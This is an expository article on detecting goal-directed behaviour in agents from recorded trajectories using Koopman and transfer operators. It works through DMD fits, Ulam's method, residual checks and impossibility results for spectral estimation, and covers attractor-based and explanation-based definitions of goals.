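# Identifying goal-directed behaviour from trajectories with Koopman and transfer operators

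## Agents as dynamical systems, and what a goal would look like in one

Koopman and transfer operators are mathematical tools for describing how a system changes over time. When the system is an agent, such as a robot, a trained game-playing program or a foraging animal, they bear on the old question of what an observer can learn about the agent's aims, including whether it has any, from only a record of its positions, readings or moves.

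The restriction to outward behaviour goes back to the beginnings of cybernetics, the study of control in machines and animals. *Behavior, Purpose and Teleology* (Rosenblueth, Wiener and Bigelow, 1943) sets out a method that examines an object's output and how that output relates to its input, and ignores the object's internal structure. *Goal-Directedness is in the Eye of the Beholder* (2025) draws a similar division in current work on AI systems, between approaches that estimate goals from observed behaviour and approaches that probe a model's internal states for them, and finds problems with both. Probes depend on what the internal states mean, while behavioural measures depend on the assumptions in their formal definitions of "goal" and "agent". Operator methods are behavioural, so their results depend heavily on those definitions.

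### From a policy to a map

A *state* is the set of variables that, together with the rule of motion, determine what happens next. For a ball rolling on a table, the state is its position and velocity. Position alone is not enough, because two balls at the same spot may be moving in different directions. A *trajectory* is a time-ordered record of states or measurements, with or without the actions taken. A *policy* is the rule an agent uses to pick an action based on what it observes.

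Write $x(t)$ for the state at step $t$ and $u(t)$ for the action. The environment turns the two into the next state, $x(t+1) = f(x(t), u(t))$, and the policy supplies the action, $u(t) = \pi(x(t))$. Substituting one into the other gives

$$x(t+1) = f\big(x(t), \pi(x(t))\big) = F(x(t)).$$

An agent and its environment form a *closed loop* when the policy feeds actions back into the environment. As long as both stay fixed, the closed loop is an ordinary dynamical system with a single map $F$ from each state to the next, and the action no longer appears as a separate variable. Someone who records only states can at most recover $F$, not the separate contributions of the agent and the environment.

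Most of what follows uses one small example. An agent moves on a line and has a target at 3. At each step the policy outputs a move of half the remaining distance, $u = (3-x)/2$, and the environment adds it to the position $x$, so the next position is $F(x) = (x+3)/2$. Starting from 11, the agent visits 7, 5, 4 and 3.5, and keeps getting closer to 3 without reaching it.

In a small enough world, we can write $F$ as a table. *Functional Graphs for Predicting and Explaining Goal Failure in Sparse Goal-Conditioned RL* (2026) does this for agents trained by reinforcement learning to reach a given cell of a grid. For each cell, the table lists the cell that the trained policy's highest-rated action leads to. Because there are finitely many cells and each has exactly one successor, every path eventually repeats. It ends at the goal cell, at another cell where the agent gets stuck, or in a loop.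 A policy trained to reach the goal can produce any of these endings.

A single fixed $F$ is a strong assumption. An agent that keeps learning changes $F$, and if an agent has memory, the state must include it. Randomness is less of a problem, because the operators below still apply if we use averages instead of exact values.

### Following measurements instead of states

An *observable* is any function of the state whose value an observer can follow over time: battery charge, distance to a wall, or the position $x$ itself. Budišić, Mohr and Mezić (2012), in *Applied Koopmanism*, compare it to a sensor probe. Instead of tracking the states, the analyst tracks the readings that the states produce. The *Koopman operator* $K$, which Bernard Koopman proposed in the 1930s, sends an observable to its value one step later:

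$$(Kg)(x) = g(F(x)).$$

$K$ maps functions to functions. If $g(x)$ is a sensor's reading in the present state $x$, then $(Kg)(x)$ is its reading one step from now. For the agent on the line, $K$ turns the observable $g(x) = x$ into $(x+3)/2$ and $g(x) = x^2$ into $(x+3)^2/4$.

The operator is linear even where $F$ is not. Mezić, Cortés and colleagues (2026), in *Koopman operator theory*, a tutorial for control engineers, prove it in one line. Combine two sensors $g$ and $h$ into one that reports $a$ times the first reading plus $b$ times the second. At a state $x$, the forecast of the combined sensor is

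$$a\,g(F(x)) + b\,h(F(x)),$$

which is $a$ times the forecast of $g$ plus $b$ times the forecast of $h$. The adding and scaling happen after $F$ has acted, so the shape of $F$ never enters.

The drawback is that $K$ generally acts on an infinite-dimensional space of functions, even when the state is a single number. For example, if $F(x) = x^2$ and we start with the observable $x$, one step turns it into $x^2$, another into $x^4$, and another into $x^8$, so no finite list of these powers is closed under further steps. Budišić and colleagues acknowledge this drawback and add that the operator picture has no immediate connection to physical intuition. Any computation has to truncate the list of functions, which introduces errors that depend on the fitting method.

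The *transfer operator* $P$, also known as the Perron–Frobenius operator, follows distributions where $K$ follows readings. Release many copies of the agent with starting states spread according to a distribution $\rho$; after one step their spread is $P\rho$. The two operators are duals, or adjoints, as *On the numerical approximation of the Perron-Frobenius and Koopman operator* (2015) sets out:

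$$\int g(x)\,(P\rho)(x)\,dx = \int (Kg)(x)\,\rho(x)\,dx.$$

In words, the average reading over the copies after they move equals the average forecast over the copies before they move. Suppose half the copies start at 11 and half at 5. After one step they are at 7 and 4, so their gaps from 3 are 4 and 1, which average 2.5. The gaps forecast from 11 and 5 are 4 and 1, which also average 2.5. When the dynamics are random, $Kg$ is the expected next reading given the present state, and the two averages are still equal.

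The two operators carry the same information in principle, but estimating them takes different data. Budišić and colleagues point out that estimating $P$ takes many starting points spread over the whole region of interest but only short runs, while $K$ suits fewer starts and longer runs. Their example is a jet engine, which engineers start a few times and leave running rather than start thousands of times for a few seconds each. Logs of a deployed agent usually also contain few starts and long runs, so they suit $K$. A simulator that can start the agent in any state makes it practical to estimate $P$ as well.

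### Eigenfunctions and the mode expansion

Among all observables, a few change in an especially simple way. An *eigenfunction* $\varphi$ is an observable that each step only multiplies by a number $\lambda$, its *eigenvalue*:

$$K\varphi = \lambda\varphi.$$

On the line, $\varphi(x) = x - 3$ is one. At the next state its value is $(x+3)/2 - 3 = (x-3)/2$, so its eigenvalue is 0.5. The constant function 1 is another, with eigenvalue 1, as it is for every system. Raw position is neither, but it is a sum of the two, $x = 3 + (x-3)$, and that sum gives the agent's whole future:

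$$x(t) = 3 + 0.5^t\,(x(0) - 3).$$

Starting from 11, three steps shrink the gap of 8 to 1 and put the agent at 4.

The general version is the *mode expansion*. If an observable is a sum of eigenfunctions, $g = \sum_i c_i \varphi_i$, then each application of $K$ multiplies every term by its own eigenvalue, and after $t$ steps

$$g(x(t)) = \sum_i c_i\, \lambda_i^t\, \varphi_i(x(0)).$$

Time enters only through $\lambda_i^t$, and the starting state only through $\varphi_i(x(0))$. The coefficients $c_i$, called *Koopman modes*, depend on the chosen observable, while the eigenvalues and eigenfunctions depend only on the dynamics, so switching sensors changes only the coefficients. If a sensor's coefficient for some term is zero, no amount of data from that sensor will reveal that term.

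Eigenvalues may be complex numbers, with a size and an angle. A term decays if its eigenvalue's size is below 1, grows if it is above 1, and persists if it is exactly 1. The angle is how far the term turns at each step, so it sets the frequency of oscillation. A positive real eigenvalue has angle zero, so its term does not oscillate. Budišić and colleagues work out a three-state cycle, which can describe an agent that patrols three rooms in a fixed order forever. Here $K$ is a 3-by-3 matrix that permutes the rooms, and its eigenvalues are the three cube roots of 1. All three have size 1 because the patrol repeats without decaying. Two of them have angles of plus and minus a third of a turn, which corresponds to a period of three steps.

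*Koopman-Operator Spectral Decomposition for Nonlinear Motion Suppression in Dynamic Contrast-Enhanced MRI* (2026) applies the same reading of eigenvalues to medical scans. It separates the slow uptake of a contrast dye, whose eigenvalues lie near the positive real axis, from the sudden movement of a patient swallowing, whose eigenvalues lie far from the unit circle.

Eigenfunctions are useful for studying goals because of where they are zero. Let $x^*$ be a resting point, so that $F(x^*) = x^*$. Then $\varphi(x^*) = \varphi(F(x^*)) = \lambda\varphi(x^*)$, so $\varphi(x^*) = 0$ unless $\lambda = 1$. An analyst who recovered the eigenfunction $x - 3$ from data could read off the target, 3, without being told it. But the same algebra holds for $\lambda = 2$, where trajectories move away from the resting point, so the zero is little evidence of a target until the analyst has checked that $|\lambda|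 < 1$.

An *attractor* is a set of states that nearby trajectories approach and stay near, and its *basin* is the set of starting states that lead to it. Mezić and colleagues describe how, in a stable system, the attractor is the set of states where all the decaying eigenfunctions are zero, whether it is a single point or a cycle.

An operator's spectrum is the collection of its eigenvalues plus any continuous part. A long list of eigenvalues is not evidence of many separate processes, because the product of two eigenfunctions is also an eigenfunction, with the eigenvalues multiplied. On the line, $(x-3)^2$ has eigenvalue 0.25, $(x-3)^3$ has 0.125, and so on indefinitely, all from one agent doing one thing.

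The other property is that a continuous change of coordinates with a continuous inverse leaves the eigenvalues unchanged, as Budišić and colleagues prove. Suppose the recording device stores $y = e^x$ instead of $x$. The agent's motion now follows the nonlinear rule $y(t+1) = e^{1.5}\sqrt{y(t)}$, but $\ln y - 3$ still halves at every step, as $x - 3$ did. The continuous part of the spectrum comes from chaotic motion. No sum of eigenfunctions can represent it, so Mezić and colleagues add an integral to the mode expansion.

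### Goals as attractors

The agent on the line ends up at 3. Whether 3 is a goal depends on how we define "goal", and writers have defined it in two rather different ways.

In the attractor account, behaviour is goal-directed when it converges on a small target set from many starting points and recovers after a disturbance. This account builds on the work of Rosenblueth and colleagues, who defined purposeful behaviour as behaviour that one may interpret as directed to a final condition, in which the object stands in a definite relation, in space or time, to another object or event. A target-seeking torpedo meets this definition, but a clock does not, however orderly its running, because it does not move towards a final condition.

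They also tied purpose to negative feedback, a mechanism in which the remaining error controls the behaviour. The agent on the line has this mechanism, since its move is half the error. If a general gain $k$ replaces the half, so that $u = k(3-x)$, the eigenvalue of $x-3$ becomes $1-k$. With $k = 1.5$ the eigenvalue is $-0.5$, and the agent goes from 11 to −1, 5 and 2, overshooting each time but settling. With $k = 2.5$ the eigenvalue is $-1.5$, and the agent goes from 11 to −9 to 21, overshooting by more each time. Rosenblueth and colleagues described the same failure in a light-seeking machine that overcorrects, and in patients with cerebellar disease whose hand swings more and more widely as a glass of water nears the mouth. The patient plainly has a goal, and the feedback comes from the target, but the target is not an attractor, so a search for attractors will miss this goal and that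 of any other agent that pursues something and fails.

Later versions of the account emphasise convergence. *Goal Attributions in Biology* (Okasha, 2022) reviews the philosopher Ernest Nagel's view that goal-directed systems are marked by plasticity, the ability to reach the goal by different paths and from different starting points, and persistence, the ability to stay on course through internal adjustments when something interferes. *The Meaning and Origin of Goal-Directedness* (Heylighen, 2022) derives both properties from the idea that a goal is a far-from-equilibrium attractor, with the system compensating for disturbances as long as they leave it inside the same basin of attraction.

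Alex Flint's essay *The ground of optimization* is the best-known statement of this idea in AI safety research. It defines an optimising system as one that tends to evolve from a broad basin towards a small set of target configurations despite disturbances, and it treats agent and environment jointly, much as the closed loop does. One of Flint's examples is a short program that finds the square root of two by gradient descent on $(x^2-2)^2$. If someone overwrites the current estimate while the program is running, later steps correct the error.

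Flint overstates the basin by including every number that the variable can hold. With the step size in the essay's own code, a starting estimate of −1 converges to minus the square root of two, 0 does not move because the slope there is zero, and 100 diverges. The example still works because a wide range of positive starting estimates reaches the right answer, but the error shows that one can misjudge a basin even with only ten lines of source code to read.

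The ball in a bowl has been the hardest case for this account. The ball rolls to the bottom from wherever it is released inside the bowl, and returns there if pushed. Nagel added a requirement to exclude such cases, but Okasha calls that requirement somewhat obscure. Heylighen excludes the ball by restricting goals to systems far from equilibrium. *Goal-directedness*, an older Principia Cybernetica Web page by Heylighen and Joslyn, explains that a stable system returns to equilibrium without doing any work, whereas a goal-directed one must intervene to hold a state that would otherwise not be an equilibrium. A thermostat-controlled room in winter meets this condition, unlike the ball.

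Energy is an awkward criterion for software, however. *Agnosiophobia in a virtual agent* (2026) studies moving creatures in Lenia, a family of simulated worlds in which simple local rules produce lifelike patterns. The creatures meet many of the classic criteria for goal-directedness, but their world has no overt energy variable, so Heylighen's restriction rules them out. The study leaves open whether a measure could be based on the geometry of a basin alone.

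Flint instead counts the ball as a weak optimising system. A barrier in the ball's path stops it. Adding a robot whose job is to get the ball to the bottom produces a combined system that can handle the barrier too, so Flint counts that system as more robust. Goal-directedness is then a matter of degree, depending on how many kinds of disturbance a system can withstand. *Defining optimization*, a page by the research group Dovetail, also counts attractors as optimisers, but treats agents as the more interesting class of optimiser. It acknowledges that no formal definition is generally accepted.

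Suppose a bead on a spring sits in syrup so thick that each second it covers half the remaining distance to its resting point at 3. Sampled once a second, its map is $F(x) = (x+3)/2$. The bead and the agent share every eigenvalue and eigenfunction, and no amount of data from undisturbed trajectories can distinguish them. Distinguishing them requires an intervention or knowledge that the positions do not contain.

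### Goals as the best explanation

On the rational-action account, a system has a goal when the best way to explain or predict its behaviour is to treat it as maximising a reward or minimising a cost. The test goes back to the philosopher Daniel Dennett, who, as *Agency Is Frame-Dependent* (2025) recounts, asked how useful it is to understand a system in terms of goals. Evolutionary biologists routinely reason this way. Okasha gives the example of female rats that kill malformed offspring. Biologists explain this as if the mother knew the young would not survive and chose not to waste resources on them. Okasha asks whether such statements are literally true or a valuable fiction.

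One advantage of this account is that an agent can have a goal without ever settling. The goal can be a rate of increase, or a ranking of every state against every other. The attractor account can sometimes cover such agents after a change of variables. For example, a missile chasing a plane does not converge to a fixed position, but its distance from the plane does converge. An agent that accumulates something without limit is harder to describe in this way.

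The weakness of such explanations is that they are too easy to find. *Agency Is Frame-Dependent* observes that one can credit a rock with the goal of rolling down a hill, or of convincing all observers that it is a rock. *Defining optimization* recalls the general argument behind such examples, that any sequence of choices maximises some utility function. *Agency Is Frame-Dependent* concludes from this that whether a system meaningfully has a goal depends, in nearly all cases, on an arbitrarily chosen reference point. "Arbitrary" seems too strong, because we can test some goals by moving the target and checking whether they correctly predict where the agent will go. The rock's supposed goal of convincing observers is never tested in this way. But the observer still has to say in advance what counts as a good explanation, since the trajectory does not determine this.

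More than one cost function may explain an agent's behaviour equally well. Suppose the agent on the line chooses each move to minimise $(x+u-3)^2 + u^2$, the squared distance left over plus the squared effort. Setting the derivative with respect to $u$ to zero gives $u = (3-x)/2$, which is the halving policy. If we raise both terms to the fourth power instead, the best move still splits the distance equally, so the policy and every trajectory are the same. The two costs penalise distance from 3 differently, but we cannot tell from this agent's behaviour in this environment which one it is minimising.

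The same problem arises in biology. Freshwater plankton change depth over the course of the day. In an example that Okasha discusses, the philosopher Larry Wright took the goal of this movement to be constant light and its biological function to be a constant oxygen supply. Okasha thinks the real advantage is more likely something like avoiding predators. Light, oxygen and predation risk vary together in a lake, so a record of depths fits all three explanations. Wright suggested experimenting with artificial light, which breaks the correlation.

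### Attractors, objectives and regimes

An observer can ask three questions about a recorded trajectory, and each needs different evidence. One is where the behaviour settles, and from which starting states. The answer depends on the attractors and their basins, which an observer can study directly through the operators' eigenfunctions and the zeros of those eigenfunctions.

Another question is what *objective* (reward, cost or utility function) the behaviour serves. After answering the question about attractors, the observer still has to show that the attractor is a goal and then recover the function behind it. The first step is difficult, as with the bead in syrup, and the second is harder still because of the problem illustrated by the pair of cost functions above.

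An agent's behaviour can change over time. A warehouse robot may fetch goods for hours, go to its charger, and then fetch goods again. Each activity is a *regime*, a group of states that the system stays in for a long time before switching to another. Neither regime is an attractor in the strict sense, because the robot eventually leaves it. In a system that switches at random, slow switching produces eigenvalues just below 1. A term with eigenvalue 0.999 takes about a thousand steps to shrink to a third of its size, so in a short recording it is hard to distinguish from one that never decays.

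## Estimating the operator from trajectories and checking the result

We found the target of the agent on the line from the eigenfunction $x-3$, but we derived that eigenfunction from a formula for $F$, which an observer would not have. An observer has to estimate the operator from recorded positions, usually by least squares. The fit takes a few lines of code and always returns eigenvalues, but most of the difficulty is in deciding which of them to trust.

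### A fit by hand

Suppose the record is 11, 7, 5, 4. We cut it into *snapshot pairs*, each containing a state and the next state: (11, 7), (7, 5) and (5, 4). The order of the pairs no longer matters, so we could also pool pairs from many short runs.

Next we choose a set of observables, called the *dictionary*. Here it contains the constant 1 and the position $x$. For each observable, we find the combination of current dictionary values that best predicts its value one step later. The constant does not change, so its best predictor is itself. For the position, we find the numbers $a$ and $b$ that minimise the sum of $(y-a-bx)^2$ over the pairs, where $y$ is the next position. This gives $a=1.5$ and $b=0.5$ with zero error, because the three pairs lie exactly on a line.

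The coefficients go into a matrix with one column per observable:

$$\hat K=\begin{pmatrix}1 & 1.5\\ 0 & 0.5\end{pmatrix}.$$

The second column shows that $x$ becomes $1.5+0.5x$. The eigenvalues are 1 and 0.5, and the eigenvector for 0.5 is $(-3, 1)$, which represents the observable $-3\cdot 1+1\cdot x$, or $x-3$. This observable is zero at 3, and 0.5 is smaller than 1, so the fit puts an attracting resting point at 3. The agent never came closer than 4 in this record, so the fit found the target by extrapolation, which worked only because the dictionary suited the dynamics.

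*Dynamic mode decomposition* (DMD) is this procedure with the measured variables as the observables. If we apply it to the raw position and leave out the constant, the best fit is $y\approx 0.68x$. The eigenvalue is now 0.68 and the eigenfunction is $x$, which is zero at 0, so an analyst would conclude that the agent is heading for 0. The fit looks reasonable, since it predicts 7.4, 4.7 and 3.4 where the true values are 7, 5 and 4.

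The choice of data can also spoil the fit. If recording starts after the agent has settled, every pair is (3, 3) up to rounding. The observable $x$ then equals three times the constant observable, so the least-squares problem has no unique solution. Estimating the rate of approach and the basin requires data from before the agent settles.

### Larger dictionaries

*Extended DMD* allows any dictionary of observables $g_1,\dots,g_N$, including nonlinear ones. With $M$ snapshot pairs $(x_m,y_m)$, it computes two tables of averages,

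$$\hat G_{ij}=\frac1M\sum_{m=1}^M g_j(x_m)\,\overline{g_i(x_m)},\qquad \hat A_{ij}=\frac1M\sum_{m=1}^M g_j(y_m)\,\overline{g_i(x_m)},$$

and then the matrix $\hat K=\hat G^{-1}\hat A$ and its eigenvalues. (The bar denotes complex conjugation, which makes no difference for real observables.) $\hat G$ measures how strongly the observables correlate with one another in the present, and $\hat A$ how strongly their next values correlate with their present ones. For the three pairs above, $3\hat G$ has rows (3, 23) and (23, 195), $3\hat A$ has rows (3, 16) and (23, 132), and $\hat G^{-1}\hat A$ is the matrix that we found by hand.

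*Rigorous data-driven computation of spectral properties of Koopman operators for dynamical systems* (Colbrook and Townsend, 2021) describes the limit of the fit as the number of pairs grows. This limit applies the true operator to a combination of dictionary entries, then projects the result back onto the combinations of those entries. If one step takes an observable outside these combinations, the fit drops the part that lies outside.

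The estimate therefore has an estimation error, from having finitely many pairs, and a projection error, from having finitely many observables. Mezić and colleagues analyse the two separately. More pairs reduce only the estimation error. *Adversarial dynamical systems characterize when data-driven learning succeeds or fails* (Colbrook, Mezić and Stepanenko, 2024) reports a test with 50 observables in which the estimation error fell roughly in inverse proportion to the square root of the number of pairs, so halving it required about four times as many pairs.

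The projection error depends on the dictionary, and no single method of choosing one works for every system. Colbrook and colleagues use several dictionaries in the same paper. For a system with two variables, they use bump-shaped functions, each large near one centre and small elsewhere, and choose the centres with a clustering algorithm to cover the data evenly. For a simulated fluid, they use the dominant spatial patterns in the recorded flow. For a heartbeat recording, they use delayed copies of the signal (delay embedding), which also helps when the measurements leave out part of the state. Their theory requires only that combinations of the dictionary functions can approximate any given observable as closely as we like as the dictionary grows. This is a mild requirement, and a dictionary of practical size may still approximate some observables poorly.

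Extended DMD needs pairs that cover the region of interest, and enough of them to estimate every entry of two $N$-by-$N$ matrices. It does not need the agent's actions, though a variant called DMD with control adds a separate term for inputs. Analysts who suspect that the map is drifting can refit the operator over a moving window.

### Estimating the transfer operator by counting

*Ulam's method* estimates the transfer operator by dividing the state space into cells and counting moves between them. Suppose the record on the line is a little longer: 11, 7, 5, 4, 3.5, 3.25. We use cells of width 2 that start at 2, 4, 6, 8 and 10. The agent goes from the cell 10–12 to 6–8, and from there to 4–6. Of the two steps that begin in 4–6, the first (5 to 4) stays in the cell and the second (4 to 3.5) goes to 2–4, where the agent remains for the rest of the record.

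Dividing each count by the number of steps that start in the cell gives a table of transition probabilities:

| From | to 2–4 | to 4–6 | to 6–8 | to 10–12 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2–4 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 4–6 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0 | 0 |
| 6–8 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| 10–12 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 |

The eigenvalues are the diagonal entries: 1, 0.5, 0 and 0. The distribution for eigenvalue 1 has all its weight on cell 2–4, which contains the target. Cell 8–10 is missing because the agent never visited it.

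The agreement on 0.5 is partly luck. If we move every boundary up by one, so the cells start at 3, 5, 7, 9 and 11, the agent leaves every cell on its next step until it reaches 3–5, and the eigenvalues are 1, 0, 0 and 0. We can still identify where the agent comes to rest, but we can no longer recover how fast it approaches.

Ulam's method is closely related to extended DMD. If each observable in the dictionary is 1 inside one cell and 0 elsewhere, $\hat A$ contains the transition counts and $\hat G$ the visit counts, both divided by $M$, and $\hat G^{-1}\hat A$ is the table above. The table forecasts observables, and its transpose moves distributions forward in time. The analyst chooses cells instead of functions, which is easier to interpret but requires a lot of data in high dimensions. With ten cells per variable, a robot with six variables has a million cells, and estimating the transitions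 from each cell requires visits to it.

Colbrook and colleagues note that the method typically requires increasing the number of samples for a fixed set of cells, then increasing the number of cells, and that even then it does not always converge reliably. Smoothing the dynamics with a little artificial noise can help, but the amount of noise also has to be tuned.

### Spurious eigenvalues

An $N \times N$ matrix has $N$ eigenvalues, counting repeats, whatever operator it approximates. For example, the Koopman operator of the Lorenz system, a chaotic model of convection, has no eigenvalue except 1 on the attractor, but extended DMD with 300 observables returns 300 eigenvalues. A *spurious eigenvalue* is an eigenvalue of the fitted matrix that does not belong to the true operator. Spurious eigenvalues can appear even with perfect, unlimited data, because they come from projecting the operator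 onto the span of the observables.

Colbrook and colleagues give the example of a point that moves on a circle, doubling its angle at each step. The observables are the waves around the circle, where wave number $j$ completes $j$ cycles in one turn. One step turns wave $j$ into wave $2j$. A dictionary that stops at wave 100 contains waves 25, 50 and 100 but not 200, so the projection replaces wave 200 by zero. Every wave except the constant leaves the dictionary after enough doublings, so all eigenvalues of the fitted matrix are 0 except the one for the constant. The true operator has no eigenvalue of 0, because that would require an observable to vanish after one step, and this map preserves the average squared size of every observable. The zeros remain in a larger dictionary, because each wave still leaves it after more doublings.

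Analysts have long relied on rules of thumb to deal with this. Colbrook and Townsend mention two: checking whether an eigenvalue persists when the dictionary changes size, and checking whether its eigenfunction evolves along trajectories as the eigenvalue predicts. The zeros in the circle example pass the first check.

### The residual check

The other rule of thumb leads to a proper test. For a candidate eigenvalue $\lambda$ and eigenfunction $\varphi$, we compare the value of $\varphi$ at each next state with $\lambda$ times its present value:

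$$\mathrm{res}(\lambda,\varphi)^2=\frac{\sum_m|\varphi(y_m)-\lambda\varphi(x_m)|^2}{\sum_m|\varphi(x_m)|^2}.$$

The *residual* is zero if the candidate satisfies the eigenvalue equation on all the data. In *residual DMD*, Colbrook and Townsend compute it from $\hat G$, $\hat A$ and a third table, which contains the correlations among next values and uses the same data.

They stress that the residual has to measure the error against the true operator, and that earlier work measured it against the fitted matrix. On the circle, for example, the matrix equation holds exactly for wave 100 and the candidate eigenvalue 0, so a residual computed from the matrix is 0. The formula above gives 1 because it uses the wave's real next values, which are not all zero.

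On the line, the pair 0.5 and $x-3$ has residual 0. The mistaken pair, 0.68 and $x$, has a residual of about 0.06, small enough that an analyst could easily accept it. Suppose the data are instead (7, 5) and (−1, 1), with one start on each side of the target. The best fit without a constant is still 0.68, but the residual rises to 0.24. Like the fit, the residual is an average over the recorded states, so an error in a region the agent rarely visits barely affects it.

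The further ahead we want to predict, the smaller the residual has to be. Colbrook and colleagues show that if the residual is $\varepsilon$ and the operator does not enlarge observables, the error in the rule $\varphi(x(t))\approx\lambda^t\varphi(x(0))$ grows at most in proportion to $t\varepsilon$. A residual of 0.06 therefore supports an eigenvalue over a few steps, but it is poor evidence about where an agent will end up. With a residual of 0.001, the rule can hold for hundreds of steps.

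If the dictionary has as many observables as there are pairs, the fit can usually reproduce any record exactly, and every candidate then has zero residual on those pairs. The analyst can avoid this by computing residuals on pairs not used in the fit. Noise can also make a true eigenfunction fail the check. If the agent on the line adds noise to each move, $x-3$ still has eigenvalue 0.5, but the next readings scatter around the average that the operator predicts, and the residual includes this scatter. The analyst can correct for it by averaging over repeated runs from the same state or by subtracting an estimate of the noise.

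### Tests on an oscillator and on Arctic sea ice

Residual DMD can remove spurious eigenvalues from an existing list. The main algorithm of Colbrook and colleagues instead lays a grid over the complex plane and, at each grid point $\lambda$, computes the smallest residual that any combination of dictionary observables achieves. It then searches near each grid point for the values of $\lambda$ that minimise this residual, and returns them as its estimate of the spectrum, with an error bound for each.

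They compared it with extended DMD on the Duffing oscillator, which we can picture as a particle in a landscape with two valleys, at positions 1 and −1, separated by a hill at 0. With friction, the particle spirals to rest in one of the valleys, so the system has two attractors. Without friction, it keeps its energy and moves forever. To build the dictionary, they started 10,000 short runs at random positions and velocities, then centred bump-shaped functions on clusters in the resulting data. They drew fresh pairs for the fit and gave both methods the same data and dictionary.

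Extended DMD did not converge in either version of the oscillator. It kept producing spurious eigenvalues as the dictionary grew, while the error of the new method shrank. The same happened with the Lorenz system, another chaotic system, a heartbeat recording and sea surface heights. Among the additional examples, Extended DMD converged only for fluid flowing past a cylinder in a repeating pattern.

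The comparison is somewhat harsh on extended DMD because it scores each method by the largest residual among all the eigenvalues the method returns. A single bad eigenvalue is enough to give a method a poor score, so an algorithm that selects for small residuals has an advantage. The test shows that the full list from extended DMD is untrustworthy, but some eigenvalues in it may still be accurate.

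The sea-ice data make this plain. They consist of monthly satellite measurements of ice concentration from 1979 to 2021, at 97,877 grid points. Colbrook and colleagues ran extended DMD and computed a residual for each eigenvalue. Many were spurious, and only 17 had small errors:

| Eigenvalues | Number | Behaviour |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | mean ice cover |
| size 1, at multiples of one-twelfth of a turn | 11 | yearly cycle and its harmonics |
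| size slightly below 1 | 5 | slow decline, alone or combined with the seasons |

The decaying eigenvalues are the interesting ones because they were hard to distinguish from spurious ones. Their average decay time is 233 months, which corresponds to an eigenvalue of size about 0.996. The ice loss they describe is concentrated in the Barents and Kara Seas. An earlier study that used DMD without error bounds had not found this decay rate in the Arctic. When Colbrook and colleagues repeated the analysis separately for 1980–1999 and 2000–2019, they found the decay in both periods, and it was slightly faster in the later one.

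Forecasting offers a test that does not depend on residuals. Across 132 three-year forecasts, a model using only the terms with small errors beat a DMD model, especially at long range. The DMD model kept its spurious terms, but it also used a different, simpler dictionary. Either difference could explain the gap, so the result is weaker evidence for the residual check than it looks. In a separate test of predicting whether each location would have ice or open water, the model beat both a deep-learning system and a leading physical model at every lead time from two to six months.

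The error bounds are also less certain for the ice than for the oscillator. The record covers about 500 months, which is short for a dictionary of comparable size, and the proofs that an estimated residual gives a guaranteed bound rely on facts about the dynamics that nobody knows for the Arctic.

### What no algorithm can guarantee

Colbrook and colleagues prove that no *single-limit* method can avoid such assumptions. These methods have a single parameter $n$, and their output should approach the true spectrum as $n$ grows. The parameter may stand for the number of pairs, the size of the dictionary, the computing time, or all of these growing together by some rule. The result holds even if the method can measure the map at any number of points and to any precision. The target is the set of all $\lambda$ for which we can make the residual arbitrarily small by choosing the observable.

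They prove the result for two classes of system:

- continuous, invertible maps of a disc to itself that preserve area;
- smooth, invertible maps of the interval from 0 to 1 to itself, with a common bound on their derivatives, which may stretch some lengths and shrink others.

For either class, no deterministic single-limit method converges to the correct spectrum for every map in the class. A randomised single-limit method can guarantee at most a 50% probability of converging correctly on any given map in the class.

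The ceiling describes the worst case, so it does not imply that a randomised method fails on half of all systems. A method could succeed on every system that an engineer meets. The theorems do not measure how often failures occur. Colbrook and colleagues point out that both classes contain widely studied systems, but their statement that the failures are not rare edge cases goes further than the proofs.

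The proof for the disc works by changing the system while the algorithm runs. It uses two maps. The half-turn of the disc returns every point to its start after two steps and has spectrum 1 and −1. The twisted map turns different rings of the disc by different amounts, and its spectrum is the whole unit circle. After finitely many measurements of the twisted map, one can bend the half-turn so that it agrees with all of them to within their precision, without changing its spectrum. Colbrook and colleagues therefore run the algorithm on the twisted map until it returns a value near the imaginary number $i$, which lies on the circle but far from 1 and −1. They then substitute the bent half-turn, put a new twist into a smaller disc around the centre where the algorithm has not yet taken measurements, and repeat. In the limit, this produces a bent half-turn with spectrum 1 and −1, yet the algorithm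 keeps returning values near $i$.

This failure occurs because the required averaging time is unknown. The entries of $\hat G$ and $\hat A$ are averages over data, and such averages have no universal rate of convergence. For example, a robot may patrol three rooms for a year before it visits a fourth, and an observer could not tell from the first year's data that more observation was needed. There is therefore no general rule for how many pairs a dictionary of a given size requires.

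On the interval, the cause is that transient behaviour is hard to tell from settled behaviour. In the maps that Colbrook and colleagues construct, every state strictly between 0 and 1 moves towards 1 through a series of ever shorter intervals, and the spectrum depends on the long-run ratio of successive lengths. The construction alternates between two ratios, switching each time the algorithm's output matches the current one, so the algorithm can never determine whether the present rate of approach is the final one. Mathematically, the difficulty comes from *non-normality*, which here means that the eigenfunctions are not perpendicular to one another. For a non-normal operator, a candidate eigenvalue can have a tiny residual and still be far from the true spectrum.

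The interval example also shows that the theorem does not rule out finding an attractor. An observer could easily find that the trajectories all end up at 1, even though a single-limit method cannot reliably recover the spectrum.

### Which guarantees an agent can have

The averaging problem disappears if we know the map's *modulus of continuity*, a bound on how far apart two states can be after one step, given how far apart they were before it. For the agent on the line, each step halves the distance between any two states, so the bound is half the original distance. We can use this bound to work out how finely to sample to compute an average to a given accuracy. Every continuous map on a closed, bounded region has a modulus of continuity, but the observer must know it in advance.

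The transient problem disappears if the map is *measure-preserving*, so that it moves volume around without squeezing or expanding it. The residual then gives the distance to the true spectrum. Some systems that lose energy can do without this condition, if we know another bound that converts residuals into distances. (One passage in the paper matches the two conditions to the two problems the other way round, but its theorems support the matching given here. The maps of the disc preserve area and still defeat every algorithm.)

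Without these conditions, the spectrum is still computable, but only by taking limits one after another. For example, we might let the number of pairs grow without end for each fixed dictionary, and only then enlarge the dictionary. In practice this means that the analyst never knows when to move on to the next stage. Colbrook and colleagues work out how many limits each case requires:

| What the observer knows about the map | Successive limits |
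|---|---|
| it is continuous | 3 |
| it is continuous and measure-preserving | 2 |
| its modulus of continuity | 2 |
| its modulus of continuity, and that it is measure-preserving | 1, with error bounds |
| it has finitely many states | 1, with a known rate of convergence |

Even when both conditions hold, no single-limit method can always determine whether the operator has an exact eigenvalue other than 1. The same 50% ceiling applies to randomised methods. Colbrook and colleagues recommend looking for approximate eigenfunctions, which have small but nonzero residuals, because a single-limit method can find and verify them.

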